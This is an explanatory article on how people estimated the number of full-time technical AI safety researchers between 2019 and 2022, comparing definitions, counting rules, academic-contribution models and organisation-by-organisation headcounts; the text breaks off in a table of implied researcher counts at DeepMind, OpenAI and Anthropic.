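# Estimates of the number of full-time technical AI safety researchers, 2019 to 2022

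## Why AI safety researchers were counted, and where they worked

Technical AI safety research is machine-learning, mathematical or conceptual work on making artificial intelligence (AI) systems safe. Between 2019 and 2022 the field was small and very new. Estimates by career advisers, forum authors, investors and survey authors put the number of people working in it full time at between about 50 and about 300. In these counts, "AI safety" usually meant only work to reduce catastrophic or existential risk from advanced AI. An existential risk is a threat of human extinction or of some equally permanent disempowerment of humanity. The counts mostly excluded research on self-driving cars or on bias in hiring software.

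### What the researchers did

In *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective*, Ngo (2022) argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI) may surpass people at a wide range of important tasks within the coming decades, and that without substantial action to prevent it, such systems would likely pursue goals that people find very undesirable. This concern motivates the field, and researchers call the task of preventing such an outcome "alignment". In *Fortune*, Kahn (2022), in *OpenAI says its making progress on "The Alignment Problem"*, described the problem more plainly as the difficulty of making sure that an AI system does what humans want it to do. Estimators often used "alignment" and "AI safety" as synonyms.

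Some of the work looked like ordinary machine learning. OpenAI, the San Francisco company that built the GPT language models, used human feedback to train a version called InstructGPT. Raters compared several of the model's answers to the same request. The researchers trained a second model to predict which answers raters would prefer, then used its scores to train the language model to give better-rated answers. The method depends on raters being able to tell good answers from bad ones, which gets harder as tasks become more difficult. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) therefore paired it with work on AI systems that help people evaluate other AI systems.

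Chris Olah's group at Anthropic, a company that former OpenAI staff started in 2021, studied the inside of neural networks. The group looked for circuits, small sets of connected units that together perform an identifiable job. With enough circuits identified, a researcher could in principle use them to determine what a network computes instead of inferring it from the network's outputs.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit in Berkeley, did more theoretical work on a problem it called eliciting latent knowledge. Suppose an AI system predicts the state of the world and acts on its predictions. ARC's researchers wanted to train a second model, a "reporter", to answer questions truthfully based on what the first had worked out. Training the reporter on questions that people can already answer may not achieve this, because a reporter that outputs whatever a human observer would believe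 also scores perfectly on those questions, but fails when the observer is wrong. The researchers proposed training strategies to avoid this problem, then searched for counterexamples to them.

AI governance, which is separate from technical research, covers research and advocacy on the policy, strategy and institutions that shape AI. *AI risk intro 2*, a primer on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats the choice of policies as a further question beyond the technical one. For example, designing a test for deceptive behaviour in a language model is technical research, while drafting a rule that requires companies to run the test is governance.

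It was harder to separate safety research from capabilities research, the work that makes AI systems more able, because a model that follows instructions better is also a better product. In an August 2022 survey of the field by Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland, Larsen guessed that Anthropic had sped up capabilities by publishing its work on scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size, data and computing power. A similar dispute arose in the comments on a profile of AI risk that Benjamin Hilton wrote the same month for 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. One reader argued that tools for understanding models, or for making them more robust, give companies the confidence to deploy models sooner. Someone replying on Hilton's behalf argued that people who aim at safety should move things towards it on the whole, even if they sometimes err. That may well be right,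 but a claim about the average doesn't help an estimator decide whether to count a particular engineer.

### Why anyone wanted the number

Most of the demand for these estimates came from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do good using evidence and reasoning, and that funded and staffed much of the field in these years. People in the movement often choose a career or a grant by first comparing whole problems. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) created a framework for doing this, and 80,000 Hours developed it further.

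80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* splits the good that one extra person does into factors that multiply together. Scale is how much better the world would be if people solved the problem. Solvability is the fraction of the problem that doubling the effort would solve. Neglectedness depends on how many people or dollars the problem already has, because that determines the proportional increase from adding one more person. Only neglectedness depends on something that an estimator could, in principle, count.

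The argument for caring how many people work on a problem is that returns diminish. People tend to take the best opportunities first, which leaves less valuable work for those who join later. 80,000 Hours thinks returns most likely diminish logarithmically. On that assumption, a field of N people achieves something like k × ln(N), where k is a constant, and one more person adds roughly k/N. A newcomer to a field of 10,000 therefore adds about a hundredth as much as a newcomer to a field of 100. 80,000 Hours converted this into a neglectedness score that falls by two points for every tenfold increase in staff, so a problem with 100 full-time staff scores 8 and a problem with 10,000 scores 4.

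The number was used in career advice. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* describes the framework as the organisation's way of advising people on which problems are most pressing. In an earlier profile of AI risk, Wiblin reported that fewer than 100 people worldwide worked directly on the problem and scored it 8 out of 12 for neglectedness, in line with the rubric. Hilton's 2022 profile also gave an estimate of the workforce alongside his judgements of scale and solvability. Grant-makers had a similar interest in the number. *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, an index of research projects, opens by observing that nobody can optimise an allocation of resources without knowing the current one.

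Most of the counting was done to judge how neglected AI safety was, and a rough figure was enough for that. On the 80,000 Hours neglectedness scale, 50 people score about 8.6 and 300 people about 7.0, so the entire published range changes the score by only about a point and a half. By comparison, Hilton noted that expert estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe ran from 0.5% to well over 50%, a more than hundredfold spread, or four points. In *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people working on reducing AI risk*, he explained that he had spent only about two days on a revised figure because he doubted that further work would change it enough to affect anyone's decision. Measuring how fast the field grew requires much more accurate figures, since an error that shifts a neglectedness score by half a point can look like several years of growth.

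*Against neglectedness* objected that 80,000 Hours relied too heavily on neglectedness, at the expense of the traits of the individual choosing a career, and that the argument fails for problems where progress yields little until the solution is complete. AI safety could be such a problem, if a partial solution protects nobody. 80,000 Hours itself conceded, tentatively, that returns might increase at very small scales, and a field of 100 people is arguably that small. When a reader asked why so few people worked on AI safety after so many years of attention, Hilton pointed to a shortage of senior researchers who could train newcomers. If that shortage limits the field, another junior researcher may add much less than k/N implies, and another mentor much more.

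The estimates also depend on how "AI safety" is defined. Under a narrower definition, fewer people work on it and it appears more neglected. 80,000 Hours warned that narrowly defined problems tend to look more pressing than broad ones, and that a motivated person could exploit this. The organisations that published low figures were often trying to recruit people into the field, which is a reason to look closely at their definitions, though not evidence that they distorted the numbers. One commenter on Hilton's revised estimate thought the emphasis on people "directly" working on existential risk was likely to backfire. The commenter argued that it left out researchers whose work was technically indistinguishable from that of the people counted, and that it encouraged an us-versus-them attitude at a time when concern among AI researchers was growing on its own.

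### Headcount and full-time equivalents

A headcount is the number of people working on a subject, whatever share of their time they give it. A full-time equivalent (FTE) is one person's full working time. For example, a university lab might have a professor who spends a quarter of her time on AI safety, two students who each spend half of theirs, and an engineer who works on it full time. The lab's headcount is 4, its FTE figure is 2.25 (0.25 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 1), and its number of people working full time on AI safety is 1.

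All of these describe the same lab correctly. The FTE figure is the relevant one for the neglectedness argument, which concerns how much effort a problem receives, and Hilton said he would ideally estimate FTE. But counting the names on staff pages and author lists gives a headcount. To convert that to FTE, the estimator has to guess how people divide their time.

### Where the researchers worked

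The employers fell into a few broad types. Larsen and Lifland's survey gives a rough idea of the employers' size in the summer of 2022, but the two described it as a best guess, and the organisations had not endorsed it.

| Type of employer | Example | Size according to Larsen and Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Company | DeepMind | About 20–25 FTE on two alignment teams; over 1,000 FTE in the company |
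| Company | OpenAI | 30 alignment researchers; 100 capabilities researchers |
| Company | Anthropic | About 35 technical staff (marked uncertain) |
| Nonprofit | Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | 11 research staff |
| Nonprofit | Redwood Research | 12–15 research staff |
| Nonprofit | Alignment Research Center | 3 researchers |
| University | Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), Berkeley | About 20 FTE (marked uncertain) |
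| University | Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), Oxford | About 3 in a group on AI incentives; about 20 in all (marked uncertain) |
| University | David Krueger's lab | 7 students |
| Independent | Steven Byrnes and others on "brain-like" AGI | About 4 researchers |

The rows use different units ("technical staff", "research staff", "students" and "FTE"), so a total of the right-hand column would mix them.

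Safety researchers at OpenAI and at DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google's parent company, formed small teams within much larger organisations, so total staff counts are almost useless for estimating how many people there worked on safety. Anthropic described safety as its purpose, but its staff also built and trained large language models, so an estimator could defend counting nearly all of its technical employees or only a fraction.

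The nonprofits were easier to count because they were small and did little besides safety research. MIRI worked on the mathematics of goals and agency, and Redwood Research worked on interpretability and on adversarial training, which means training a model on inputs chosen to make it fail. In *Announcing the alignment research center*, Christiano (2021) wrote in April 2021 that he was now working full time on the Alignment Research Center (ARC). In early 2022, *ARC is hiring!* listed two research staff, Paul Christiano and Mark Xu, and a plan to hire one or two more. Full-time salaries ranged from $150,000 to $400,000. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the *Alignment Research Center* records a little over $260,000 from Open Philanthropy by July 2022, enough to pay one researcher at those salaries for about 8 to 21 months.

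University groups mixed safety with other subjects. CHAI, led by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, brought together professors and graduate students with quite different agendas, including Russell's proposal for machines that remain uncertain about what people want and so defer to them. FHI studied many questions about humanity's long-term future, and only a few of its staff did technical work on AI. Individual professors such as Krueger, Jacob Steinhardt and Sam Bowman also ran their own labs, where students might spend one year on safety and the next on something else.

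Some independent researchers lived on grants from funds linked to effective altruism, and others were attending training programmes. Larsen wrote most of the survey while attending one of these, SERI MATS, with John Wentworth as mentor. One entry in the survey is roughly one person's summer project, or about a quarter of an FTE over a year.

No official register or statistical office counted technical AI safety researchers. Statistical offices sort workers by occupation and industry, so they would put a safety researcher at DeepMind in the same category as a colleague who makes the models more powerful. The two differ in the purpose of their work, which payroll and tax records don't contain. The field also had no licence to practise and no professional body with a membership list. Larsen and Lifland complained that no good source existed on who was doing what in technical alignment. They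 published their own attempt expecting it to be partly wrong, and relied on readers to correct it.

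## Who counts as a full-time technical AI safety researcher

There was no register of technical AI safety researchers, so estimators had to decide who counted as one, and many published figures with hardly any definition. tlevin (2022), in *(Even) More Early-Career EAs Should Try AI Safety Technical Research*, wrote that only 100 to 200 people did such research full time. In the comments, Gavin Leech, who had made his own count two years earlier, called this a serious undercount and guessed that about 600 people were working seriously on at least one alignment project. When tlevin replied that he had meant full-time equivalents (FTE), Leech lowered his guess to 350 to match that unit. Leech cautioned against relying on either of his numbers.

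### The written rules

Three estimates came with written rules for deciding who counted. In one, an organisation-by-organisation count published on the Effective Altruism Forum in September 2022, Stephen McAleese defined AI safety as work done to reduce existential risk from advanced AI. He required technical research to bear directly on AI safety, and included both machine learning and conceptual work, such as the Alignment Research Center's work on eliciting latent knowledge. He counted research scientists, research engineers and research analysts as researchers.

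McAleese also wrote that he would count only full-time researchers. But because he wanted to measure research capacity, he counted full-time equivalents (FTE), which include part-time work. His later update, *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025), gives all its totals in FTE, with about 600 in technical work, compared with about 300 in 2022.

His decision to include engineers matters because job titles can be a poor guide to who shapes the research. In 2022 the Fund for Alignment Research, a small nonprofit, had four research scientists and five research engineers, and expected all of them to help set its research direction. Leaving out the engineers would exclude more than half of these nine people. At Redwood Research, there was no clear line between having ideas and implementing them.

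Benjamin Hilton of 80,000 Hours was stricter. In *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people working on reducing AI risk*, he gave three guidelines:

- He left out people who were still building skills for a career in the field, even if they already thought of themselves as on that path.
- He included researchers, engineers and other staff who seemed to work directly on technical safety or on governance. He left out machine-learning engineers whose systems might be useful for safety research but did not have it as their primary purpose.
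- He counted only the time people spent on work related to potentially existential risks. Research on other harms from AI may help indirectly, and he left that out too.

Hilton admitted that the second boundary was uncertain, and he estimated the number of people in "complementary" roles separately. He also tried to allow for disagreement about definitions in his margin of error, so that his figure would be a truthful answer across a range of plausible definitions. His 90% interval of 200 to 1,000 people, which includes governance, therefore reflects some uncertainty about definitions as well as about the facts. This is sensible for a single figure, but it makes the interval harder to compare with one from an estimator who fixed a definition first and was unsure only how many people met it.

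The third and shortest set of rules comes from *State of AI Report* (Hogarth and Benaich, 2021), an annual survey of the AI industry by two investors. They counted researchers in "long-term AI Alignment" at seven leading organisations, a mix of companies and university groups, and left out broader safety research on nearer-term issues. They described alignment as research on how to ensure that increasingly powerful systems have goals aligned with humanity. Their notes on the count contain no rule for students, engineers or part-time staff. The executive summary refers to an even narrower group, researchers working full time on AI safety "at the major AI labs".

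| | McAleese (2022) | Hilton (2022) | Hogarth and Benaich (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which work counts | Work to reduce existential risk from advanced AI | Work directly on existential risk from AI | Long-term alignment, without nearer-term safety |
| Unit | FTE | FTE | Researchers, with no rule for part-time work |
| Engineers | In | In, unless their systems are not primarily for safety research | No rule |
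| People in training | No written rule, but in his count | Out | No rule |
| Where the researchers work | Any organisation, or independently | Any organisation; no rule on independents | Seven leading organisations |

McAleese defined safety research by its purpose, while Hogarth and Benaich defined it by its subject. A researcher who tries to reduce existential risk by making today's image classifiers harder to fool would meet McAleese's definition, but Hogarth and Benaich could fairly call her subject a nearer-term issue and exclude her. A mathematician who studies the goals of very advanced agents out of curiosity, with no particular fear of catastrophe, might meet Hogarth and Benaich's definition but not McAleese's. Hilton also used purpose, but required the work to be directly connected to it and gave no measure of directness.

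### Five hard cases

Most people in the field are easy to classify. For example, a full-time mathematician at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute counts under both McAleese's rules and Hilton's. The table below describes five invented people who are harder to classify. One is a student who hopes her research will help to prevent a catastrophe, but her experiments use ordinary image classifiers. She and the professor in the table work at universities that are not among Hogarth and Benaich's seven organisations.

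| Case | McAleese | Hilton | Hogarth and Benaich |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhD student working on robustness | In, given her purpose | Probably out, as indirect work; no rule on whether a PhD is training | Out |
| Infrastructure engineer at Anthropic | Probably in; no rule for work that serves both safety and products | Probably out | No rule |
| Trainee on a research programme | In | Out | No rule, but outside the seven organisations |
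| Professor giving a fifth of her time | 0.2 FTE | 0.2 FTE, if that time goes to direct work | No rule on part-time work, but outside the seven organisations |
| Grant-funded independent researcher | In | In; no rule against it | Outside the seven organisations |

On these readings, the same five people add up to 4.2 FTE for McAleese (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.2 + 1), 1.2 for Hilton (0 + 0 + 0 + 0.2 + 1), and either zero or one for Hogarth and Benaich, depending on whether the engineer counts. Real totals differ by much less because most of the people in them are easier to classify.

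Robustness is a model's ability to keep working when its inputs are noisy, unusual or chosen by someone hostile. Whether the student counts depends on why she studies it, which is hard to establish. Her supervisor may have written a grant application about medical imaging, and she may care about existential risk but never mention it in a paper. She might also be unsure of her purpose, and a rule based on motive doesn't cover that case. Her student status also makes her hard to classify. Hilton excluded people who were "skilling up", which could describe any PhD student, but doctoral students also write a large share of machine learning papers. McAleese counted master's and PhD students who were studying AI safety.

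An infrastructure engineer at Anthropic might maintain the software that spreads a training run across thousands of chips. Both the company's interpretability researchers and its paying customers need the models she helps produce. Hilton's exclusion seems to apply to her, unless the estimator accepts that Anthropic builds its models primarily for safety research. Hogarth and Benaich counted 42% of Anthropic's staff as alignment researchers, the highest share among the seven organisations. They did not publish their criteria, so readers cannot tell whether that figure includes infrastructure engineers.

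McAleese and Hilton disagree about whether to count trainees. McAleese counted participants in the training programmes SERI MATS and Refine, while Hilton would have excluded those still learning and not yet contributing. Both positions are defensible, since some trainees publish useful research within weeks and others decide that the field isn't for them.

An FTE figure also depends on the period it covers, which none of the three rules specifies. The choice of period hardly matters for permanent staff, but it mattered more as short programmes and summer fellowships multiplied. According to one reader of McAleese's count, SERI MATS had about 31 fellows in the summer of 2022. If they worked full time for three months, they would add 31 to a count of people working in August, but only about 8 to an average over the year.

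The rules agree on how to count professors, but the fraction of their time spent on safety is hard to estimate. Independent researchers are easy to include in principle, but they are hard to find.

### How much academic research to include

Cases like these can shift an estimate by tens of people, perhaps a hundred, but the decision whether to count academic AI researchers can shift it by thousands. Many university researchers study robustness or interpretability without considering existential risk. In *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, Leech (2020) argued that estimates of the field had left these people out, and that their contribution, even after a harsh discount, might be as large as that of the researchers everyone counted. He was highly confident that the contribution was notable, but not in his specific numbers.

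Leech first separated EA safety from academia. He used "EA safety" for work at the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, at the safety teams of DeepMind and OpenAI, and by independent researchers. Perhaps a third of this work took place at universities, but he assigned that third entirely to EA safety so that nobody would be counted in both groups. He used several overlapping lists of names to estimate the size of EA safety.

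For academia, he worked from the top down. He estimated that between 84,000 and 103,000 academic computer scientists worked on AI. This excluded social scientists and philosophers, as well as companies, which he assumed published about a tenth as many AI papers as academia. He could ignore these groups because he wanted a lower bound.

He then needed the share of all this work that was relevant to controlling a very advanced AI. He built it from four fractions:

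- **C** is the share of AI work that aims at capabilities.
- **S** is the share of AI work on short-term safety, meaning the safety of systems that exist now or will exist soon.
- **CS** is the share of capabilities work that overlaps with short-term safety.
- **SL** is the share of short-term safety work that overlaps with long-term safety.

The safety-relevant share of academic AI research, SR, is then

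SR = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

The first term covers work that starts out as capabilities research, such as Leech's example of robustness. If a little noise reliably breaks a system, the system is both less safe and less useful, so a researcher who fixes the fault for commercial reasons has also done short-term safety work. Some of that work may later help with advanced systems. The second term covers work that was short-term safety research from the start. S must exclude whatever the first term already covers. Otherwise, the sum would count a robustness paper twice if it qualifies as both capabilities and safety research.

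Both terms rely on what Leech called the mid-term safety hypothesis. In its weak form, this is the claim that at least some work on current systems will transfer to the alignment of AGI. In a still weaker form, the work need only help in some way, for example by persuading sceptical specialists that the problem exists. In support of the hypothesis, Leech cited a 2020 review by the researchers Andrew Critch and David Krueger for a list of relevant research areas, including parts of algorithmic fairness, in which people outside effective altruism did most of the work. He also noted that transparency, which means making the goals and properties of trained systems visible to people, was a core mechanism in 6 of the 11 alignment proposals that the researcher Evan Hubinger had recently summarised.

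Leech discounted adjacent academic work by 80% relative to work aimed explicitly at AGI. He said he had set the discount very high for the sake of argument. He also ignored several advantages of academia, including senior researchers who can train students, influence on policy and access to government funding.

The following inputs are illustrative, not Leech's own: 90,000 researchers, with C at 80%, S at 2%, CS at 5% and SL at 10%. The first term is 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.004 and the second is 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002. SR is their sum, 0.6%, which comes to 540 people, or 108 after the discount.

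SL appears in both terms, so the formula simplifies to SR = SL × (C × CS + S), and SR is directly proportional to SL. In the example, the part in parentheses equals 6%, or 5,400 people who do some kind of short-term safety work. Multiplying 5,400 by SL gives the number whose work matters for advanced AI.

| SL | SR | People | After the 80% discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.06% | 54 | 11 |
| 5% | 0.3% | 270 | 54 |
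| 10% | 0.6% | 540 | 108 |
| 20% | 1.2% | 1,080 | 216 |
| 50% | 3% | 2,700 | 540 |

By comparison, Leech's range for the number of academics, from 84,000 to 103,000, moves the undiscounted result only from 504 to 618. SL, the relevance of the academic work to long-term safety, affects the result most and has the least evidence behind it. Leech recognised that SL would be close to zero if short-term and long-term safety were two separate classes of problem. Someone who believes they are can leave academia out of the count, but an SL of 50% implies that the published estimates omit most of the field.

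Commenters on his post offered a little evidence about SL in particular subjects. One, who was deploying AI models in radiology clinics, thought that more than 90% of research on explaining AI models did very little to show how they work mechanically. He pointed to experiments in which popular explanation methods did little to help people predict what a model would do. Another disputed the value of formal methods, which are techniques for proving that a program meets a precise specification. He argued that nobody can yet write a specification for "doesn't manipulate us", so for now there is nothing to prove. Neither commenter offered a measurement, and SL could be low in these two subjects but high in robustness.

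Leech got the figure of 540 "people" by multiplying a number of people by C, S and the overlaps, which are shares of work. The figure could therefore represent 540 academics whose research is entirely relevant, or 5,400 whose research is one-tenth relevant, so nobody could list them by name. McAleese's count, by contrast, is made up of individuals whom a reader could in principle look up and whose inclusion they could dispute.

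### The dispute over the model

Buck Shlegeris, who later started Redwood Research, put about 30% weight on Leech being roughly right about the relative contributions. He thought it more likely that the discount was too small, because alignment probably needs really focused attention and people trying to do something else will not help much with the core problems. He also compared the nine useful academic contributions Leech had listed, from about two decades, with two from EA safety in the previous year that seemed more significant than any of them.

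Leech answered that the nine were the ones he had happened across, and that if someone with his shallow knowledge of AI could think of nine, there were probably many more. That is a fair point about numbers, but it doesn't address the comparison of quality. Leech agreed that weighting contributions by value would be better than counting people, and said he had counted people because it was easy.

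Shlegeris guessed that EA safety did about 70% of the value-weighted work, and inferred a discount much larger than 80%. Whether that follows depends on the sizes of the two groups, including the number of direct researchers, which was what everyone was trying to estimate. If direct researchers produce 70% of the value, academics produce 30%, or three-sevenths as much. With 100 direct researchers, the 540 academics from the example above are together worth about 43 direct researchers, or 0.08 each, which implies a discount of 92%. With 300 direct researchers, the academics are worth about 129, or 0.24 each, and the discount is 76%, a little below Leech's.

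One commenter was even less sure how much less useful research becomes when its author has never considered that AI might pose an existential risk. He thought the loss might be only 10%, but would not have been very surprised by 98%. Discounting the same 540 academics by those amounts gives between 11 and 486. Leech had hoped that the overlap fractions would capture some of the difference between trying to solve a problem and solving it by accident, but he conceded that they might not. The discount is therefore hard to separate from SL, and a sceptic who lowers both because academics "aren't really working on alignment" may be counting the same fault twice.

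One reader argued that almost all EA safety work speeds up safety relative to capabilities, while most mainstream work is neutral or does the reverse. If so, the academic contribution might be negative, which no discount between 0 and 100% can represent. Another reader pointed out that some parts of safety are complements. If a safe system needs both robustness and alignment, a thousand extra people on robustness do not make up for a shortage in alignment. Leech accepted this and said he had not meant that direct work was unnecessary.

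Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours agreed with Leech's central point but noted that it applies to most of the problems his organisation compares. Another commenter said it would be odd to call animal welfare not neglected because so many academics study animals. By this reasoning, adjacent research should lower the priority of AI safety only if it helps AI safety more than adjacent research helps other causes. Todd thought the effect would be larger for causes that appear very small, so AI safety might look less neglected compared with climate change but perhaps not compared with other tiny fields. 80,000 Hours already scored neglectedness on direct effort alone and allowed for indirect effort under solvability, on the grounds that extra direct effort makes less difference to a problem that other people are solving by accident.

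Leech replied that a uniform effect would indeed leave the ranking of causes unchanged. But he thought the absolute level mattered too, because someone planning a career in AI safety would want to know whether thousands of capable people are about to enter the field. He concluded that "the numbers are wrong and the argument is sound".

Todd's objection seems right about rankings and Leech's reply about plans, but neither settles who belongs in a count of full-time technical AI safety researchers. By the plain meaning of the words, a vision researcher whose papers turn out to be one-tenth relevant to alignment is not working full time on AI safety, however useful those papers are. Leech came close to this position when he guessed 600 people in 2022 and added that he was no longer counting the indirect work he had once been obsessed with. Hilton did reuse the academic model as one of his three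 methods, but he changed its proportions to fit his narrower definition.

Another practical reason to keep the academic figure separate is that Leech's formula takes a fixed fraction of all academic AI research. If the number of AI academics rises by 20%, the "safety-relevant" figure also rises by 20%, even if nobody else has become interested in safety. One commenter expected the useful fraction to fall as the field branched out, because general progress would have diminishing returns on the specific problem. An estimate that included academics at a constant fraction would then count general growth in AI research as growth in AI safety.

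### Krueger's objection to "directly"

David Krueger, the co-author of the review that Leech had used, objected to the narrow boundary in 2023, although McAleese had counted the members of the alignment lab he led by then at Cambridge. In his comment on Hilton's estimate, Krueger wrote that the word "directly" left out researchers whose work was technically indistinguishable from the work that was counted.

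Krueger had another reason to distrust the word "directly". He wrote that the people working directly on existential risk do not know which methods reduce it most and agree on rather little. He suspected that some of their agreement came from the habits of an insular community. If he was right, estimators who use "directly" are partly recording who belongs to that community.

Some researchers who count under Hilton's rules do similar work to others who don't. Redwood Research trained a language model to avoid continuing a story with descriptions of injury. Academics had been working on safe text generation for years, and some studied descriptions of physical harm in particular. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a later article on the divide between academics and the safety community, reports a complaint about mechanistic interpretability, the study of what individual parts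 of a neural network do. Some academics who work on language models were frustrated with newcomers from the safety community who rediscovered existing methods. Hilton's rules would count someone who rediscovers such a method in order to prevent a catastrophe, but not someone who invented it for another reason.

Counting researchers by motive is a serious problem for judging neglectedness, because it will make the field look more neglected than it is. Krueger seems to be right on this point, since two papers with the same content leave the same work for the next researcher, whatever their authors' motives.

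But motive helps an estimator predict what a researcher will work on next. A researcher who wants to prevent a catastrophe has a reason to stay with the problem even when it stops yielding publishable results, while a researcher with other aims will usually follow her own field. In the article, Transformer quotes Krueger as saying that until quite recently most academics wrote off alignment as "very fringe". Academics who thought that may have produced useful work, but they are unlikely to have continued once the problem diverged from their field's interests.

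The time an estimate takes also matters. An estimator can learn an organisation's purpose from its website in a few minutes, but judging the technical content of work by 90,000 academics would take far longer, and even their motives are hard to determine. One contributor to the discussion of Larsen and Lifland's survey spent about two hours on academic papers and websites, and found that he could summarise the work quickly but could rarely tell why the researchers had done it. Krueger proposed developing clearer ideas about which kinds of work do most for safety, and building agreement about them beyond the existing community. That would give estimators a much better boundary, but nobody had one in 2022. Without one, an estimator who drops "directly" has to choose a value for SL, and in the illustrative example the discounted total ranges from 11 to 540 depending on that choice.

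So a boundary based on researchers' purpose seems unavoidable for these years. It would help to label the result as the number of people who set out to reduce existential risk from AI, and to report any estimate of adjacent research separately. This label doesn't imply that people outside the boundary do less useful work, an implication that was a large part of what Krueger disliked.

This kind of boundary also affects measurements of growth, because concern was spreading among AI researchers, as Krueger had noticed. A robustness researcher who becomes worried in 2021 and makes that worry the stated aim of her next project may move inside the boundary while running the same experiments as before. The count of AI safety researchers then rises by one without any change in the amount of robustness research.

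## Lists, laboratory counts, surveys and quick guesses

In 2017, 80,000 Hours estimated that fewer than 100 people worldwide were working on how to make AI safe. Leech quoted this at the top of *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* as one of the figures that had helped convince him to work on the problem. A 2021 presentation gave the same figure for people working full time on technical alignment, even though Anthropic, Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center had started since the 2017 estimate.

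80,000 Hours had given an upper limit on the total. An estimate that gives only an upper or a lower limit can still be useful. A list of names gives a lower limit on the number of full-time technical researchers if somebody has checked that everyone on it is one. It gives an upper limit only if it includes every such researcher, which is much harder to establish. Most lists from these years give neither, because they include people who don't qualify and omit people who do.

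### Lists of names

The most useful of the overlapping lists that Leech used in 2020 is a list of authors on the Alignment Forum, a website where AI safety researchers publish. Leech found 94 people who had posted there since late 2018, and he knew that 37 of them were full time.

The 37 is a fairly reliable minimum for mid-2020. The main reservation is that a few of them may have worked on strategy instead of technical problems. The 94 could be too high or too low as a count of full-time researchers. Some of the other 57 must have been hobbyists, who were common in the field according to Leech, and some may have been full-time researchers whose circumstances he didn't know. Researchers who published only at conferences, or whose employers kept their work private, would not be among the 94.

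The number of authors also depends on how far back one looks. In 2022, posting on the forum roughly followed Lotka's law, under which the number of authors with X publications is proportional to 1/Xⁿ, with n at about 2.3. This implies that authors with two posts are about a fifth as common as authors with one, and that about 70% of authors have posted exactly once. A longer window therefore keeps adding people who wrote a single post, while the number of regular authors grows much more slowly.

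Another list came from Larks, who reviews AI safety research each year to help potential donors. Leech counted about 110 AI researchers in the 2019 review who had published that year. They had produced about 50 paper-sized pieces of work. Leech thought most of the researchers could be described as part of effective altruism or close to it.

The figure of 110 could be too high or too low. A list like this counts a co-author who spent two weeks on one paper the same as someone who worked on alignment all year. It also misses people. The 50 pieces exclude the research that the nonprofit MIRI kept private. Larks organised his reviews by institution, which made independent researchers easy to miss, and he covered only a sample of the many publications from CHAI at Berkeley.

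Leech's other figures say more about interest in the field than about employment. An 80,000 Hours mailing group on AI safety had 400 members, "almost entirely junior people". Joining a mailing group takes a minute and doesn't require a job, and senior researchers had little reason to join one that gave career advice. Four hundred might be a fair guide to how many people were considering the field in 2020, but it sets no bound on how many were working in it. (Leech also noted a raw total of 778 in AI Watch, a public database of people and positions, but thought that it contained many false positives.)

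The lists range from 37 to 778 people, a twentyfold difference, although they were supposed to cover the same small field in the same year. Only the lowest count involved checking whether each person worked full time.

### What happened when readers checked a headcount

Leech also tried to count people organisation by organisation. He later recalled that this count, which he called extremely incomplete, came to about 300. He thought about half of the field worked on strategy and policy, so the technical part would have been nearer 150. In 2022 other forum users checked some of his entries against staff pages and what they knew from working in or near the organisations.

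| Organisation | Leech's count (2020) | Readers' figures (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| FHI | 34 | 4 in the AI safety research group; 59 staff in all |
| CHAI | 41 | 24 staff, including visiting fellows and assistants |
| MIRI | 40 | 9 on the research staff page |
| AI Impacts | 7 | At most 0.2 FTE on technical work |

Leech's four entries add up to 122. Adding the lowest figure from each row on the right gives about 37, even with all of CHAI's staff included.

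Leech explained how he had arrived at his numbers. He had counted participants in a research scholars programme at FHI, which he had expected to grow but which didn't, and he had included PhD students at CHAI. People with connections to MIRI had told him that it employed many more people than its team page listed, and Evan Hubinger, a researcher there, hadn't objected when someone suggested a figure of 20 to 50. He had meant to include strategy work for AI Impacts, which mostly studies questions about the future of AI.

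The readers' figures are also flawed, because they date from two years later, and Leech thought both FHI and MIRI had declined in the meantime. One reader who broadly agreed with the criticism still thought MIRI probably had more than nine researchers but fewer than 40. So even for a specialised organisation like MIRI, well-informed people could not agree on the number of researchers to within a factor of two.

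Staff elsewhere had similar trouble. In a forum discussion of how to count the field, somebody familiar with CHAI guessed that most people didn't know how many interns it took or how many PhD students joined in a given year. The same person doubted that they could name everybody on OpenAI's safety team without someone to correct their mistakes. Another participant suggested that one person from each organisation post an approximate number for somebody to add up, which would have been an easy way to improve on most of the published estimates.

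### The count at seven organisations

For their October 2021 report, Hogarth and Benaich did their own research into staffing at seven leading organisations. They found that fewer than 100 researchers there worked on long-term alignment, and they called this a tiny fraction of the AI research community. In the executive summary, however, they put the number of researchers working full time on AI safety at the major AI labs at fewer than 50. They did not explain the difference.

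A total of 45 would satisfy both statements, but "major AI labs" more likely meant only the companies. The seven organisations included university groups, which Hogarth and Benaich coloured red in their charts, with industry in blue.

The shares of staff that they published allow a rough test of this explanation. The share for Anthropic is 42%, and Hogarth gave shares for DeepMind and OpenAI in a 2023 *Financial Times* essay, which the market news site Today in the Markets reposted as *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*. The sizes of the companies have to come from later sources. Larsen and Lifland's 2022 survey, *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, has figures for DeepMind and Anthropic. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, a later forum post, gives a total of about 400 people for OpenAI.

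| Company | Share of staff on alignment (2021) | Later size | Implied researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 2% | Over 1,000 FTE | About 20 |
| OpenAI | About 7% | About 400 people | 28 |
| Anthropic | 42% | About 35 technical staff | 15 |

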